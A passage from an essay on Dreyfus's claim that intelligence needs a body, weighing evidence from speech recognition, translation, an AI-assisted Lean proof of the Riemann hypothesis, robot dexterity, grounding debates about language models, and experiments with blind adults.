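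Dreyfus and Dennett debated the result the next evening on The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer. Kasparov's adviser said that performance was what counted for Kasparov, and Dreyfus was willing to accept that standard. But he objected that chess was "a completely isolated domain" and that computers had always behaved miserably where relevance and meaning mattered. Dennett accused him of moving the goalposts and asked him to name tasks that the robot Cog could never do. Dreyfus answered that Cog would not understand natural language if its builders programmed it with symbolic rules, but he saw no reason why a computer that simulated the brain's neurons should not be intelligent. Earlier in the programme he had said that people make sense of facts because they are emotional creatures with bodies, but his forecast about Cog depended on its use of symbolic rules.

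### Speech and translation

Speech recognition challenged Dreyfus's argument much more than chess did, because speech was his most striking example of recognising the whole before the parts. In 1972 he wrote that "further progress is unlikely" on machines that take dictation, but machines now do this routinely. Brooks describes how in his September 2025 essay *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*. The system samples the sound perhaps 16,000 times a second, boosts the high frequencies that distinguish consonants, cuts the signal into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds, and splits each slice into frequency bands. A neural network then learns to turn these numbers into words from a large collection of recordings paired with the correct text.

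Earlier systems had used explicit models of phonemes, and Brooks reports that dropping them was critical to the success. This partly vindicates Dreyfus and Oettinger, who had suspected that listeners do not identify phonemes first and then assemble them into words. But the network also learned, without a body, to settle an unclear sound by the words around it, even though it starts from thousands of definite numbers a second. Dreyfus had inferred that a digital machine could not let the whole affect its treatment of the parts, because it starts from definite details.

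Brooks finds a trace of the human body in these systems. Engineers took the frequency bands from telephone research, which had established which parts of a voice a listener needs. The networks that label photographs have early layers modelled on cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. So copying part of how animals sense things helped, but that is far from giving a machine bodily needs or limbs.

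Early machine translation was an expensive disappointment. Dreyfus reported in 1965 that five American government agencies had spent about $16 million on it in ten years, and he classed it among the tasks at which he thought programs must fail in principle. The revival of neural networks in this century brought what Collins calls a huge leap forward in competent translation. These systems learn from large quantities of text instead of from dictionaries and grammar rules. Dreyfus had written that people learn such things from clear examples, so the machines succeeded by a method closer to his description of people than to the programs he was attacking. His prediction about hand-written rules has held up, but his suggestion that language needs bodily anticipation has not, at least for ordinary translation.

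In *Alchemy and AI*, lecture slides on the RAND report, Wollowski (2024) judged that neural networks outperformed people in three of the four fields where Dreyfus had seen stagnation. The exception was problem solving, where they soon outperformed people too. For translation, this judgment is generous if the comparison is with a good professional.

### Everyday questions

Lenat's example about the police and the demonstrators is a Winograd schema, a type of puzzle named after Terry Winograd in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed such puzzles as a test of common sense. Collins recalls that when researchers held a contest in New York, companies either refused to enter or sent machines that "performed abjectly". By 2019 language models were answering more than 90 per cent of the puzzles correctly. Those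 scores are weaker evidence than everyday use, because published puzzles can end up in the text a model learns from. People now constantly ask chatbots questions of this sort in new wording, and a chatbot can easily handle the example of Jack's second kite.

This was a worse result for Lenat than for Dreyfus. Lenat's argument that no program could start by reading assumes that a reader has to settle what a sentence means before learning anything from it. A network can learn without doing this, because each sentence changes its connections slightly and the changes add up. After millions of partly interpreted sentences about shops, presents and disappointed children, the builders of these systems never had to write down that guests bring presents to parties.

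### Mathematics

In 1965 Dreyfus made fun of W. R. Ashby, a leading figure in the field, for praising a proof by Gelernter's geometry program that the greatest mathematicians had supposedly missed for 2,000 years. The theorem was that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, the first thing many pupils learn to prove, and Pappus had published the same proof in about AD 300. Gelernter's forecast about number theory had already failed by 1965, and Dreyfus thought there was no more striking example of an early success that led to no further progress.

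On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and probably the most famous open problem in number theory. According to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's language model, and it also covers a wider family of functions. Alpöge guided the approach but has said that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

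The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after four checks:

1. The statement to be proved was the standard one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts had already examined.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same proof file.
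3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in the library.
4. Several separately written programs checked the logic of the proof file. Two of these programs come with their own proofs that they cannot accept a false argument.

According to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), one of the independent checkers processed the whole file in under 28 minutes.

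Dreyfus's table listed theorem proving in two places, depending on whether a mechanical procedure exists. Checking a finished proof is mechanical, so he would have expected computers to do it well. But no mechanical procedure exists for finding a proof in number theory, so that task belonged with chess among the problems where he thought programs would need a human sense of the whole. Claude is a network trained mostly on text, not a search program with rules of thumb, so its success leaves his doubts about rules of thumb largely unanswered. Its success does refute the view that such problems require something other than a digital computer.

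Claude was not just repeating a known argument either. People knew that the proof was correct before they could explain it to one another, and Rubinstein has been writing a guide to it in ordinary mathematical language, with help from several AI systems. On 22 November the guide was 265 pages long, and its account of the central inequality still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

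The result had precedents. In 1996 a theorem-proving program solved the Robbins problem, a question in algebra open since the 1930s. Lean's website lists more recent milestones, including a silver-medal performance by a Google DeepMind system at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and proofs of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that people and AI found together around the start of 2026. A defender of Dreyfus could fairly reply that mathematics is the subject furthest from the body, and Dreyfus himself had said that computers deal brilliantly with abstract logical relations. But he had also counted artificial intelligence's failure "to prove any interesting theorem" as a sign that the field was near its limits.

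### Long jobs on a computer

Rubinstein and Sutherland both checked the proof with Claude Code, an AI agent that types commands into a computer, reads the output and decides what to do next. Rubinstein used it on his servers at the University of Waterloo to compile 175,187 files, scan them for hidden assumptions, replay every one through Lean's own checker and then run a second checker over nearly 1.5 million declarations. His dated log includes the problems that came up. As of late 2026, such agents often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

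Etzioni had proposed nearly this in 1993, with an operating system as the environment for studying intelligence. An agent working in an operating system has to change course when a file is missing or it gets an unexpected error, so it is situated in Brooks's sense, though it has no body.

### What the successes say about bodies

If intelligence means performance, the general claim that it requires a body has done badly. Deep Blue was weak evidence against the claim, since it could only play chess and could reasonably be called a fast calculator. That description is harder to apply to a single system that proves theorems, writes software and answers questions about birthday parties. The claim survives if typing commands and receiving error messages count as acting and sensing, but then it gives no reason to build robots. Brooks, who in 1990 held that a system's symbols get their meaning from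 its dealings with the physical world, now describes language models as "self-contained language machines" that became proficient without the grounding everyone had expected them to need. He says the change made his head spin, but he also thinks the models still make things up badly.

The human-likeness claim is harder to test by results, because a machine can match people's results by a different method, as Deep Blue did. But machines' success at recognising speech and using language damages Dreyfus's main argument for the claim, which was that a machine without human anticipations and concerns would fail at both. Anyone who still holds the claim has to say where else the difference would show, or accept that it might never show in results.

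The acquisition claim concerns how a system gains its ability. The networks that transcribe and translate learned to do so without bodies, so the claim is false of those skills. But they learned from transcripts, translations and books produced by people with bodies, which is how the collective claim says a bodiless member of a community could learn. The evidence from these decades supports Collins's side of the argument more than Dreyfus's.

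This evidence doesn't address the other half of the collective claim, that a community needs bodies to create meanings in the first place. Chess networks that trained only against themselves became expert without human examples. They could do so because the rules of chess determine who has won, and nothing plays that role when a community makes up a language.

### Hands

Simon had expected physical skill to come last. He wrote that a flexible central nervous system would be "feasible long before automation of a comparatively flexible sensory, manipulative, or locomotive system". Dreyfus quoted this in 1972 and asked what would happen if the work of the nervous system depended on the ability to move about, which would make Simon's order impossible. Machines did develop in the order Simon predicted, though his dates were far off.

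Robot builders have tried to borrow the method that worked for language. For example, Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, turns camera images and instructions into movements. Its developers started with a network that had already learned from pictures and text on the web. They wrote each robot movement as a short string of numbers, for how far the hand should shift and turn and how far the gripper should close, so that the network could produce movements the same way it produced sentences. Then they trained it further on recordings of robots that people had steered through simple tasks. When the robot is running, the network outputs the numbers for one small movement, the arm makes it, and the process repeats with a new image.

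When someone asked for the extinct animal, RT-2 picked up a toy dinosaur, although none of its recorded demonstrations had taught it the word "extinct". As Collins would expect, it had learned the concept from other people's pictures and sentences on the web. In situations unlike those in the demonstrations, it succeeded about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for the previous model. But it learned no new movements from the web, and could only apply the motions in its demonstrations to new objects and words.

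Brooks thinks the newer humanoid robots have the same trouble. Companies such as Figure and Tesla plan machines that can do any manual job a person does, and in 2025 both were training them largely on video of people using their hands. Brooks calls the belief that this will work within decades "pure fantasy thinking". In a typical laboratory project, researchers record a task of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times and train a network to imitate it. That is enough for folding towels, which can be done with a crude grip and errors of a centimetre or more. Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson has set humanoids a challenge of fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do, including hanging up a shirt that has one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand.

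Brooks thinks the missing ingredient is touch. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, around 1,000 in each fingertip. In an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long, though she could still see and had feeling in the rest of her hand. Machines could learn easily from speech, pictures and text partly because people had spent a century or more working out how to record and transmit them, which nobody has done for touch. Brooks concludes that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. His company sells wheeled robots to warehouses, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but he also has more experience of building humanoids than almost anyone.

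One reader of the essay objected that Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's and would not be enough for factory work or nursing. A second reader pointed out that sceptics used to make the same argument about language, saying that a machine could not learn it from words alone without access to the things the words refer to. This is the strongest objection, because language models had surprised Brooks himself. But the same reader acknowledged that no store of recorded movement is anything like the size of the internet, and that a robot's mistakes break things. When a third reader suggested that other sensors might make up for touch, Brooks agreed and said he was arguing only against relying on ordinary cameras.

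Walking is a separate safety problem. Humanoids keep their balance by putting a lot of energy into their legs very quickly, and if one falls over, that energy goes into whatever the legs hit. A robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass, so small machines that seem harmless are a poor guide to full-sized ones. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-sized robot while it walks. A commenter who works on Digit, a walking robot made by Agility Robotics, said its makers were about 24 months from a version that could safely work alongside people, and called this a conservative estimate. "All future timelines are conservative until they are not", Brooks answered. He expects plenty of humanoids within fifteen years, but thinks most will have wheels for feet, one to three arms and simple grippers or suction cups for hands, and that people will still call them humanoid.

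## What the old arguments say about language models, 2020–2026

In the 1990s nearly everyone in the debate thought of a bodiless computer as a machine that applied rules to symbols people had typed in. Language models have no bodies either, but they are trained on text rather than programmed by hand with rules and facts. Since 2020 philosophers, linguists and computer scientists have argued over what these models lack, often using arguments similar to those of Dreyfus, Harnad or Collins.

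### A machine that neither side had described

Training starts by cutting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. It takes in a passage and estimates the probability of every possible next token. An automatic procedure then compares this estimate with the token that actually comes next and adjusts the network's connections slightly to make that token more probable. Models such as GPT-3, from 2020, have more than 100 billion adjustable connections and were trained on hundreds of billions of words.

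Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, relate this to an idea from 1950s linguistics, that one can infer a word's meaning from the contexts in which it appears. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. A symbolic program would run just as well with "G47" in place of "dog", but in a language model the vector for "dog" lies close to the one for "puppy" and far from the one for "invoice", and the model's predictions depend on these distances.

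The model also has to settle which earlier words matter to the one it is working on. Suppose it has reached "it" in "He will make you take it back". A step called attention compares a vector for "it" with a vector for each earlier word and gives each pair a score, s. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

weight of word j = exp(s_j) / (the sum of exp(s_k) over all the words k)

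If Janet's new kite scored 2, Jack's old kite 1 and the store 0, and there were no other words, the weights would be about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The model adds information from each word to its representation of "it" in these proportions. It makes many such comparisons at once and repeats this through many layers. Training sets the numbers that produce the scores, so nobody writes a rule about birthday presents.

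Companies then train the model further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare the model's answers, and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

Dreyfus had considered small networks that learn from right answers chosen by a trainer, and he credited most of the intelligence to the trainer. In a language model's first stage of training, the right answer is the next word of the text, so nobody has to supply it. Collins calls this "implicit supervision", since the patterns a network finds in English are patterns that English speakers put there. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, describe the earlier division between human and machine abilities as a cease-fire. Machines could win at tasks that people could specify by rules, while conversation, jokes and a trip to the grocery stayed human. They cite Dreyfus and Brooks for the human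 side, and they think language models have ended the cease-fire.

### The octopus

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known argument that such a machine cannot mean anything. They imagined two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands who exchange messages over an undersea telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which, and one day it cuts the cable and starts sending its own replies.

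Bender and Koller thought the octopus would eventually give itself away. If a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus would have no useful answer, because it had never come across the objects involved. As Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, language models often answer questions like this quite plausibly. People have explained many times on the web how a catapult works, whereas two castaways may never mention it.

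Without that forecast, the argument rests on the intuition that the octopus's messages mean nothing to the octopus, as Searle argued about the man in the Chinese room. Bender and Koller supported this intuition by defining meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. By that definition, a system that encounters only words has no way to learn meaning. But someone who thinks that a word's meaning lies partly in its relations to other words has little reason to accept the definition. The story is also odd evidence for embodiment, since the octopus has a body but no direct experience of coconuts or castaways.

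In "Experience Grounds Language", also from 2020, the computer scientist Yonatan Bisk and colleagues sorted the sources a system might learn from into five widening scopes: a selected body of text, the web, sights and sounds, physical action, and social life. They argued that nobody could learn a language from the radio, from television, or alone, which combines Dreyfus's demand with Collins's. Their claim may be true of children, who hear far fewer words than a model is trained on, but models became fluent from web text alone.

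Harnad still holds that words need a connection to the senses. In "Language Writ Large" (2024) he admitted that ChatGPT's abilities had surprised him, but denied that it understands. He suggested that its text carries an indirect grounding, which depends on the direct grounding of the people who wrote it. In 2016 he and his colleagues had treated dictionaries as networks of definitions and found that about one per cent of the words were enough to define all the rest. A learner that could connect that one per cent to things could in principle get the others from definitions. This makes grounding look much easier to achieve than it did in 1990, when Harnad asked for a robot that can do everything people do.

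### What grounding has to connect

Part of the trouble is that people use "grounding" for several different relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A word or inner state with a thing in the world | "Dog" and actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | A word with the system's own record of sensing and moving | "Dog" and a stored image of a dog |
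| Relational | A word with other words | "Dog" with "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | One speaker's understanding with another's | Two people who settle that they mean the same animal |
| Epistemic | A word with a store of information | "Dog" and a database entry about dogs |

They argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another without explaining how any representation comes to be about the world. They apply this criticism to Harnad's own solution too, since a stored image of a dog also needs something to make it an image of a dog.

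Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine the sensorigraph, an implant that records everything a person senses and every movement they make from birth. Engineers fit millions of people with it and train a network to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would fully connect "football" with the look of the pitch and the feel of a kick. Yet, like a language model, it would only have learned to continue records produced by other people's lives. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the recordings would carry much more information about the world than text does, but they see this as a difference of degree. The argument works well against Harnad's scheme of copies and detectors. It does not answer his demand for a robot that interacts with things itself, since the network never does.

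Coelho Mollo and Millière base their positive account on two conditions from philosophers' theories of how brain states come to be about things. The state must carry information that the system uses, as smoke carries information about fire for someone watching for it. It must also have a function, acquired through selection or learning, because a state without a function can't be wrong. Cells in the visual cortex evolved to detect edges, so a cell that fires where there is no edge is in error. Text carries information about the world because its writers interacted with the world. They argue that training on human feedback can supply the history of learning that the second condition requires, because people who know how things are reward some answers and not others.

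The argument's weak point is its reliance on raters. If they reward answers that merely sound right, the model's internal states acquire the function of pleasing raters. The argument shows how a text-trained model's states could be about the world, but whether a particular model's states are depends on how its makers trained it. Coelho Mollo and Millière also say that grounding in their sense isn't understanding. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), which builds on their distinctions, restates the collective claim in new vocabulary. It traces any reference a model has to human practice, which is reflected in how words relate to one another.

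### Thinking without senses

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, addressed the broader thesis that nothing can think unless it has been able to sense at some time. This resembles the acquisition claim, since both allow a thinker to keep thinking after losing its senses. Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, asked whether there could be a "pure thinker" that had never sensed anything and had no mental images. In the eleventh century, Avicenna imagined a similar case, in which a man created floating in space, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, would still affirm that he existed.

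Chalmers finds it easy to conceive of a pure thinker that does arithmetic or thinks "I think, therefore I am". He then considers theories that would rule it out. Some psychologists hold that all concepts come from the senses, and some philosophers hold that all thought involves the body or its surroundings. He judges that the evidence supports these claims only for some concepts and some thought. He presents his argument as a challenge to opponents. It is not a proof, because it is hard to be sure that one has conceived of thinking and not just of something that produces the right conclusions.

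Chalmers argues that a pure thinker could know about structure, for instance that certain quantities might be related by laws. It could not fully grasp "red", "painful" or "walking", and arguably could not think about Barack Obama in particular, because nothing would connect it to him. This is much like the position of Kirsh's angel with its truths about blocks. Chalmers then gives his thinker the ability to read and write. People can now tell it things about Obama, and it can think about him much as anyone thinks about a person they know only from newspapers, because the name reaches it through a chain of speakers that leads back to the man. Kirsh's example had left open whether the angel could borrow its grounding from English speakers, and Chalmers answers that for most words it could.

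Networks trained on text are surprisingly easy to adapt to control robots. To Chalmers, this suggests that training on text gives them much of the background that Dreyfus thought only skilled bodies had. The robot system RT-2 partly supports this. It learned from web images and text to recognize which toy was an extinct animal, but it did not learn any new ways of moving its arm from them.

### Relevance without concern

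Dreyfus's best argument against symbolic programs was that they needed a rule to pick out the relevant facts, another rule to apply that rule, and so on. Attention stops this regress because the weights come from training, not from a further rule. In *The Metaphysics We Train*, which reads neural networks through Heidegger, the data scientist Shakeri (2026) accepts this and agrees that Dreyfus was partly wrong about the engineering, but still denies that the networks have answered Dreyfus.

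Shakeri argues that a network treats the closeness of vectors as relevance, whereas things are relevant to people because people care about them. The weights add up to one, so everything must compete on a single scale, and nothing can matter in a way that resists comparison. Shakeri also separates uncertainty from ambiguity. A model can be 60 per cent confident in one interpretation and 40 per cent in another, but some situations, such as deciding whether to move abroad while a parent is dying, call for a commitment that probabilities can't supply.

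Dreyfus thought that a machine without concerns would fail to pick out what mattered. Shakeri grants that it succeeds and asks what it is doing when it does. This position is coherent, but it gives up the evidence of failure that Dreyfus relied on. Shakeri does make one testable claim, that systems without care cannot recognise when calculation is the wrong approach. However, chatbots do tell people that a question has no numerical answer. Shakeri could reply that they only learned to say so in training, but people also learn most of their scruples from their upbringing.

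In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) predict from similar premises that a language model will make up a fluent answer when a question calls for experience of the world, because it must always produce another token. Asked how Galileo's lessons influenced Aristotle, it might write a smooth essay, although Aristotle died nearly nineteen centuries before Galileo was born. Ackermann and Emanuilov concede that current models are less likely to make this mistake, and regard the improvement as a filter added to an unchanged design. But "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, so having to produce another token does not force a model to make something up. Their other explanation, that training has rewarded complete answers over refusals, is better, and trainers can change what they reward.

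In *Large Models of What?* (2024), Birhane and McGann rely on the enactive tradition of Varela and Thompson. They think language is an activity, most of which never reaches the page, and that engineers have mistaken it for a finished thing that a large enough body of text could contain. When two people chat about the weather, they adjust to each other's tone, pauses and interest, and the words hardly matter. Birhane and McGann also think language depends on what they call precariousness. A living body is always breaking down and has to act to keep itself going, so things matter to it, and people speak because things matter to them.

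Birhane and McGann compare a chatbot to a video game that generates new landscape wherever the player walks, but whose objects blur up close because they have no more detail. Likewise, a model always produces another answer, but it may invent specifics when pressed for them. Birhane and McGann conclude that nothing reliable connects its text to the real world. This described a chatbot of 2023 fairly well, but it does not describe an agent that runs a program, reads the error message and corrects itself, because running the program on a computer outside the text can reveal the agent's mistakes.

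Birhane and McGann's point about stakes still holds, since the agent loses nothing if the program fails. It is less clear that using language well requires having something at stake. A solicitor who drafts a stranger's lease has little at stake in it, though Birhane and McGann could reply that the solicitor still has to earn a living.

Barandiaran and Almendros take a middle position. They test language models against three conditions for an autonomous agent:

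- Its own activity must produce and maintain it.
- It must generate its own norms or goals.
- It must be the source of its dealings with its surroundings.

They judge that the models fail the first two and partly fail the third. The third verdict is the most dated, since agents now keep working on a programming job for a day or more, although a person usually assigns it.

Barandiaran and Almendros call a language model an "interlocutor automaton" and a "library-that-talks". It can take part in a real conversation without having purposes of its own, because the tasks already have a purpose built in. They don't conclude that the models are mere statistics, and they think people who dismiss them will underestimate their effects on society. Their account keeps Dreyfus's view that purposes belong to living things but drops his inference that a machine without them could not talk sensibly.

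### Brought up on the internet

Collins had predicted that machines would fail a good Turing test until somebody found a way to embed them in social life. In 2024 he wrote that neural networks "come nearer to reproducing socialisation" than any earlier kind of AI, and that the power of language removes much of the need for robots. He counts their success as support for his view, which is partly justified because he had argued for decades that a learner could acquire through conversation most of what Dreyfus thought required a body. But he had also thought that people who only read about a field would misunderstand it, and a language model learns almost entirely by reading.

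Collins now traces the fault in language models to the order in which they learn. People first learn speech and basic morals in a family, then writing and school subjects, then a trade or profession. A language model starts partway through the second stage. Collins speculates that a baby gets its first idea of truth when the people around it call the same object by the same name every time. If they called a toy "rattle" one day and "dog" the next, the child would learn neither the words nor that there is a stable world. He says the web, which offers every possible opinion, doesn't provide that stability.

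Collins asked ChatGPT who he was. It listed six books. One had a mistake in its title and the wrong date, one did not seem to exist, and two were altered titles of books by other people. To argue that the machine's lack of consciousness isn't the explanation, he imagines a newborn baby who can miraculously read and is given the whole web instead of a family. He thinks the baby would not form a stable world either.

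Collins's example doesn't fit his theory well, because the web doesn't contain quarrels about what he has written. The model probably had not retained the titles and produced likely ones, which it would also have done if trained only on accurate library catalogues. Text is also very stable in the respect he thinks matters for babies, since almost everyone who writes in English calls a dog a dog. His theory is more convincing on disputed questions, where a reader has to know whom to trust. Children learn whom to trust from a few people they depend on, and a model trained on everyone's writing has no such people.

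Collins regards training on human feedback as "retrospective socialisation", in which employees act as surrogate parents. He would prefer a machine that grew up in a family from the start, as researchers once tried with the chimpanzees Washoe and Nim Chimpsky. He also worries that if people learn from machines how to talk and judge, the company that trains the machine will decide what counts as normal.

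### What scientists say before they write

In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), Collins and Simon Thorne, a computer scientist at Cardiff Metropolitan University, argue that new knowledge first passes between people in conversation. A machine that learns from documents, they argue, gets that knowledge only once it has settled.

One of their cases is the laser that Collins studied in the 1970s. Its circuit diagram showed a capacitor the size of a car battery, which most people would have stood on the bench, but the laser failed when it was placed there. Groups that had spent time with successful builders hung the capacitor upside down in a frame above the electrode. This kept the connecting wire short enough for the laser to work, but some who copied the arrangement did not know why it mattered. The explanation in terms of inductance was written down later.

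In another case, Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. It was well written and its author was a physics professor, but the physicists recognised it as fringe work and ignored it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the journal's contributors mostly cited one another, and something about the style was wrong. Collins and Thorne think that people learn this sort of judgement by talking within small groups that admit few outsiders.

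They then tried to make language models fail on a question that nobody had written about. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, knowing that one hides a car and the others goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a swap. The contestant should accept, because the first door hides the car one time in three and the remaining door two times in three. In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass. It still recommended the swap, though the contestant could now see where the car was. Later versions took the glass into account. Collins and Thorne attribute the change to online discussion of Fraser's puzzle, or to a correction by the developers.

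In April 2025, researchers set the Monty Hall problem after an apocalypse. All 20 language models they asked recommended swapping boxes, and those that mentioned the apocalypse said it made no difference. All ten people whose answers the researchers counted raised the possibility that a survivor would rather have the goat. In that case the contestant should keep the first box, because it holds a goat two times in three.

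The contrast between people and models is striking but less clear than it looks. Of the fourteen people who replied, Collins and Thorne discarded two who gave no reason for their answer and two who got caught up in disputing the original solution. Any of these four may have ignored the apocalypse, as the models did. Collins and Thorne also predicted that models would cope within a year or two, once people had discussed the new puzzle. That makes their explanation hard to test, because any later success would seem to confirm it. Researchers would need a stock of puzzles that they never publish. Collins had improvised one, in which the goats soil their boxes on the way in, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly, a result he and Thorne call puzzling.

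Collins and Thorne's general conclusion, that models fail as soon as a question is new, is too strong. Alpöge and Claude found the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean community certified in November 2026. Collins and Thorne do allow an exception for "hypernormal" sciences, in which everyone agrees on the procedures and progress consists of solving set puzzles. They could put mathematics there, but the exception would then cover some of the hardest intellectual work there is. Their argument does hold up on a narrower point, since even a model that reads everything doesn't hear physicists tell each other which papers to ignore.

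Collins and Thorne expect machines to handle speech well enough to listen in, though a machine would first need general training in physics. They see a chance to study socialisation by varying what a machine hears and when, in experiments that would be unethical to perform on a person. This would be close to the test Selinger had described and ruled out, with a machine in place of the baby.

### A technology made of other people's words

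Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, go further than Collins and deny that large models are best seen as intelligent agents. They class the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what other people know. A market price compresses many facts about production into one number, which buyers can act on without knowing those facts. A language model similarly compresses what people have written. Someone who asks a chatbot for a covering letter is indirectly using what thousands of earlier job applicants wrote. On this view, the chatbot's personality is like Peter Rabbit, a character that makes information easier to take in.

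Farrell and colleagues think such technologies depend on creatures that can perceive and act on a changing world, revise their beliefs and form new goals, because without them there would be nothing to pass on. This is a version of the collective claim, in which the community's members make the discoveries and the machine circulates the results. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system might one day make discoveries too, but say that simply making current models larger will not produce such a system.

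The comparison explains well where the models' abilities come from. It is a less convincing reason to deny that they are agents, because models, unlike prices, can write software and try again when a first attempt fails. On Collins's view, people too get most of what they know from the groups that raised them.

### Learning from video

In a 2022 essay in the magazine *Noema*, the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that language carries only a small part of what people know. They wrote that language models have "no stable body or abiding world to be sentient of", so the models' common sense is shallow. They predicted that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence.

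In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun estimated that a large language model trains on about 10^13 tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 20 million bytes a second. The child has therefore received about 10^15 bytes through the eyes alone, around fifty times as much data as the model.

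The arithmetic is right, but common sense does not require those bytes. A child blind from birth receives none of them and still develops ordinary common sense, and Madeleine did so with hardly any use of her hands either. Much of what the eye receives also repeats what it received a moment before, whereas writers leave out nearly everything the reader can guess. The estimate suggests why machines that learn from text still struggle with shirts and peanut butter, because people seldom write down how such things move.

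LeCun's remedy is a world model, a network trained on video to predict what will happen next. It predicts a summary of the scene and leaves out unpredictable details such as the movement of each leaf. A robot could use these predictions to compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company that would build such systems.

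LeCun's proposal revives the internal models that Brooks gave up in the 1980s, but the machine learns these models, whereas programmers wrote Shakey's. LeCun's argument also requires less of a body than Brooks's or Dreyfus's did. If video is enough, a machine can learn with just a camera and needs arms only to act.

### Descent and rediscovery

Some of these writers took their arguments from the 1990s debate, in which Collins himself took part. Guo applies Collins's dispute with Dreyfus to current machines, treating language models as interactional expertise on a huge scale and robots as the test of Dreyfus's side. Coelho Mollo and Millière begin from Harnad's Chinese dictionary. Shakeri, Ackermann and Emanuilov, and Barandiaran and Almendros all cite Dreyfus, mainly for the Heideggerian picture of a creature at home in its world. Birhane and McGann draw on a related line of thought from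 Varela, Thompson and their successors.

Farrell and colleagues reach a conclusion much like Collins's, but they build on Herbert Simon, one of the main founders of symbolic AI, and on the economist Friedrich Hayek and the sociologist Max Weber. LeCun came to his view as an engineer of neural networks. He objects that the machines have too little data of the right kind, which Dreyfus never argued.

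Chalmers describes a reader who has never seen anything but can think about Obama because other people have talked about him. This reader closely resembles the socialised speaker with a minimal body whom Collins had been defending since the 1990s. Chalmers cites Dreyfus and Harnad but not Collins. He may still have known Collins's idea, but he seems to have reached his own through the philosophy of reference, in which a name is connected to its bearer through a community of speakers.

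## Experiments on what can be learned from text alone

Researchers have tested two approximations of Chalmers's imaginary reader, who has never sensed anything: people blind from birth and language models. The blind people can learn what a flamingo looks like only from what others say or by inferring it from other things they know. Language models learned only from text until companies began adding images. Experimenters put the same questions to blind people or models and to sighted people, then measure how well the answers agree.

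### What blind adults know about animals

John Locke thought that a blind man who learned that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to be the name of a texture. Marina Bedny's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University has done much of the research on what blind people learn about how things look. For *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019), the team recruited 20 adults blind from birth at a convention of the National Federation of the Blind, and compared them with 20 sighted people of similar age and education and another 35 sighted people online. Participants used cards with the names of animals in Braille or print to order the animals by size and height, and to sort 30 of them into piles by shape, then skin texture, then colour.

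Blind and sighted participants agreed least about colour, even though it was by far the easiest feature to describe. If blind people relied on remembered descriptions, such as that elephants are grey, they should agree most with the sighted about whatever is easiest to describe. To measure ease of description, the researchers had sighted participants label their piles and calculated an index that is high when people use few words and mostly the same ones. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that both groups sorted the animals in the same way, and 0 that there was no relation between their piles.

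| Sorted by | How easy it was to put into words (0 to 1) | Correlation between blind and sighted groups |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 |

Sighted participants put polar bears, sheep and swans in one pile for white animals, and pigs and flamingos in another for pink ones. Blind participants did not group the animals this way.

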